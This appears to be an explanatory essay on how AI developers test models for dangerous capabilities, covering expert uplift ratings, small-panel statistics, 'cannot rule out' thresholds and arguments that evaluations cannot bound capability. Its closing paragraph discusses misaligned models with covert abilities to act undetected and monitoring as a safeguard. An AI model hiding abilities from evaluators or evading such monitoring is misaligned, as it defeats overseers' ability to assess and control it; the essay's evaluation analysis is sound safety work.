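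The September card describes in some detail how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Human testers generally had access to extended reasoning, web search and research tools. The testing covered several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic disclosed that this version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but did not think this affected the conclusions.

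The case against CB-2 relied partly on experts who rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. This wide spread suggests that the rating depends heavily on who is using the model. Results from small panels can also owe a lot to chance. If none of three experts gives the top rating, up to 63 percent of similar experts might still do so.

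Evaluators may also have no model known to have reached CB-2 to use as a positive control. They could instead use advice from a real world-leading specialist, showing it to the raters as the model's output and counting how often it receives a 4. If it seldom did, the absence of 4s for the model would be only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

One exercise in the card came close to such a comparison. Five teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic took this to mean that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. But the grading might also have been too coarse to detect expertise, and five teams were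 too few to make detection likely. Even a result with the specialist teams in first and second place would occur by luck one time in ten.

Anthropic was more cautious about a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's second tier of concern. But the company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Few developers describe results as inconclusive, though that is often the most accurate description when a test cannot show whether a capability is present or absent.

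Another common way to rule out a capability is to compare the model with earlier ones. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, partly because its abilities in that area were comparable to those of Mythos 5. This is reasonable if the judgement about the earlier model was sound, but small increases can add up. After five increases of 10 percent each, the latest model would be 61 percent more capable than the first.

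In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a related concern about the November card for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision not to apply CB-2 but asked what score would have reversed it. Without knowing that score, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came, and so cannot apply AISI's warning. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

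OpenAI provides the clearest case of a developer saying it could not rule out a capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that the company's Astra model performed so strongly in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions.

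When the model came out as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) described it as the company's first to reach the Critical level, so the company had started taking precautions while the evidence was still incomplete. Anthropic had followed a similar rule a year earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company released the model with the stricter protections it calls ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

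A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability should specify whether the model did well on a good test, as Astra did, or did badly on a test too weak to show that the capability is absent. Both results can justify precautions, but better testing is much more likely to help in the second case.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit at all

Barnett and Thiergart argued in December 2024 that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. One reason is that it is hard to know whether testers have drawn out all of its ability. They also argue that a model with only part of a skill may learn the rest from material in its prompt, and that testers can use fine-tuning to bring out a skill only if they have examples of it. Nobody has examples of skills beyond those of any human.

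One reply is that a limit can be useful without covering every possible attack. Manufacturers rate safes by how long they withstand specific tools. The rating does not mean that a safe is unbreakable, but it helps a shopkeeper who expects burglars with those tools. Similarly, the limit for Tern applies to attackers with the weights, 80 hours of skilled work and modest computing power, not to Tern itself.

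Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse by people if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it, but these largely disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out some abilities, and they doubt that evaluators can match a well-funded state.

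For misuse, much of the disagreement is about how skilled evaluators are compared with attackers, and experiments can partly answer that question. An independent team with a realistic attacker's budget could attack the same positive controls as the evaluators. If the team found capabilities that the evaluators had missed, that would show the evaluators' limits were too low for attackers of that kind. The experiment could not show what a government might do with secret methods.

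These limits also go out of date as people find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A developer can retest a hosted model and withdraw it if necessary, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues point out that a safety case for an open model therefore needs more foresight. The evaluator should date the result, and a developer planning to publish the weights should leave a wider margin below the threshold.

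The reply is much weaker for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Barnett and Thiergart note that such a system might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out, so a limit based on human attackers may not apply to it. A developer can rely less on the capability being absent by adding safeguards that would work even if it were present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this approach. It first claims that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to act undetected, and lists the possibility that this is wrong among its limitations. Separate claims address how far monitoring and other protections would reduce the harm from a misaligned model.
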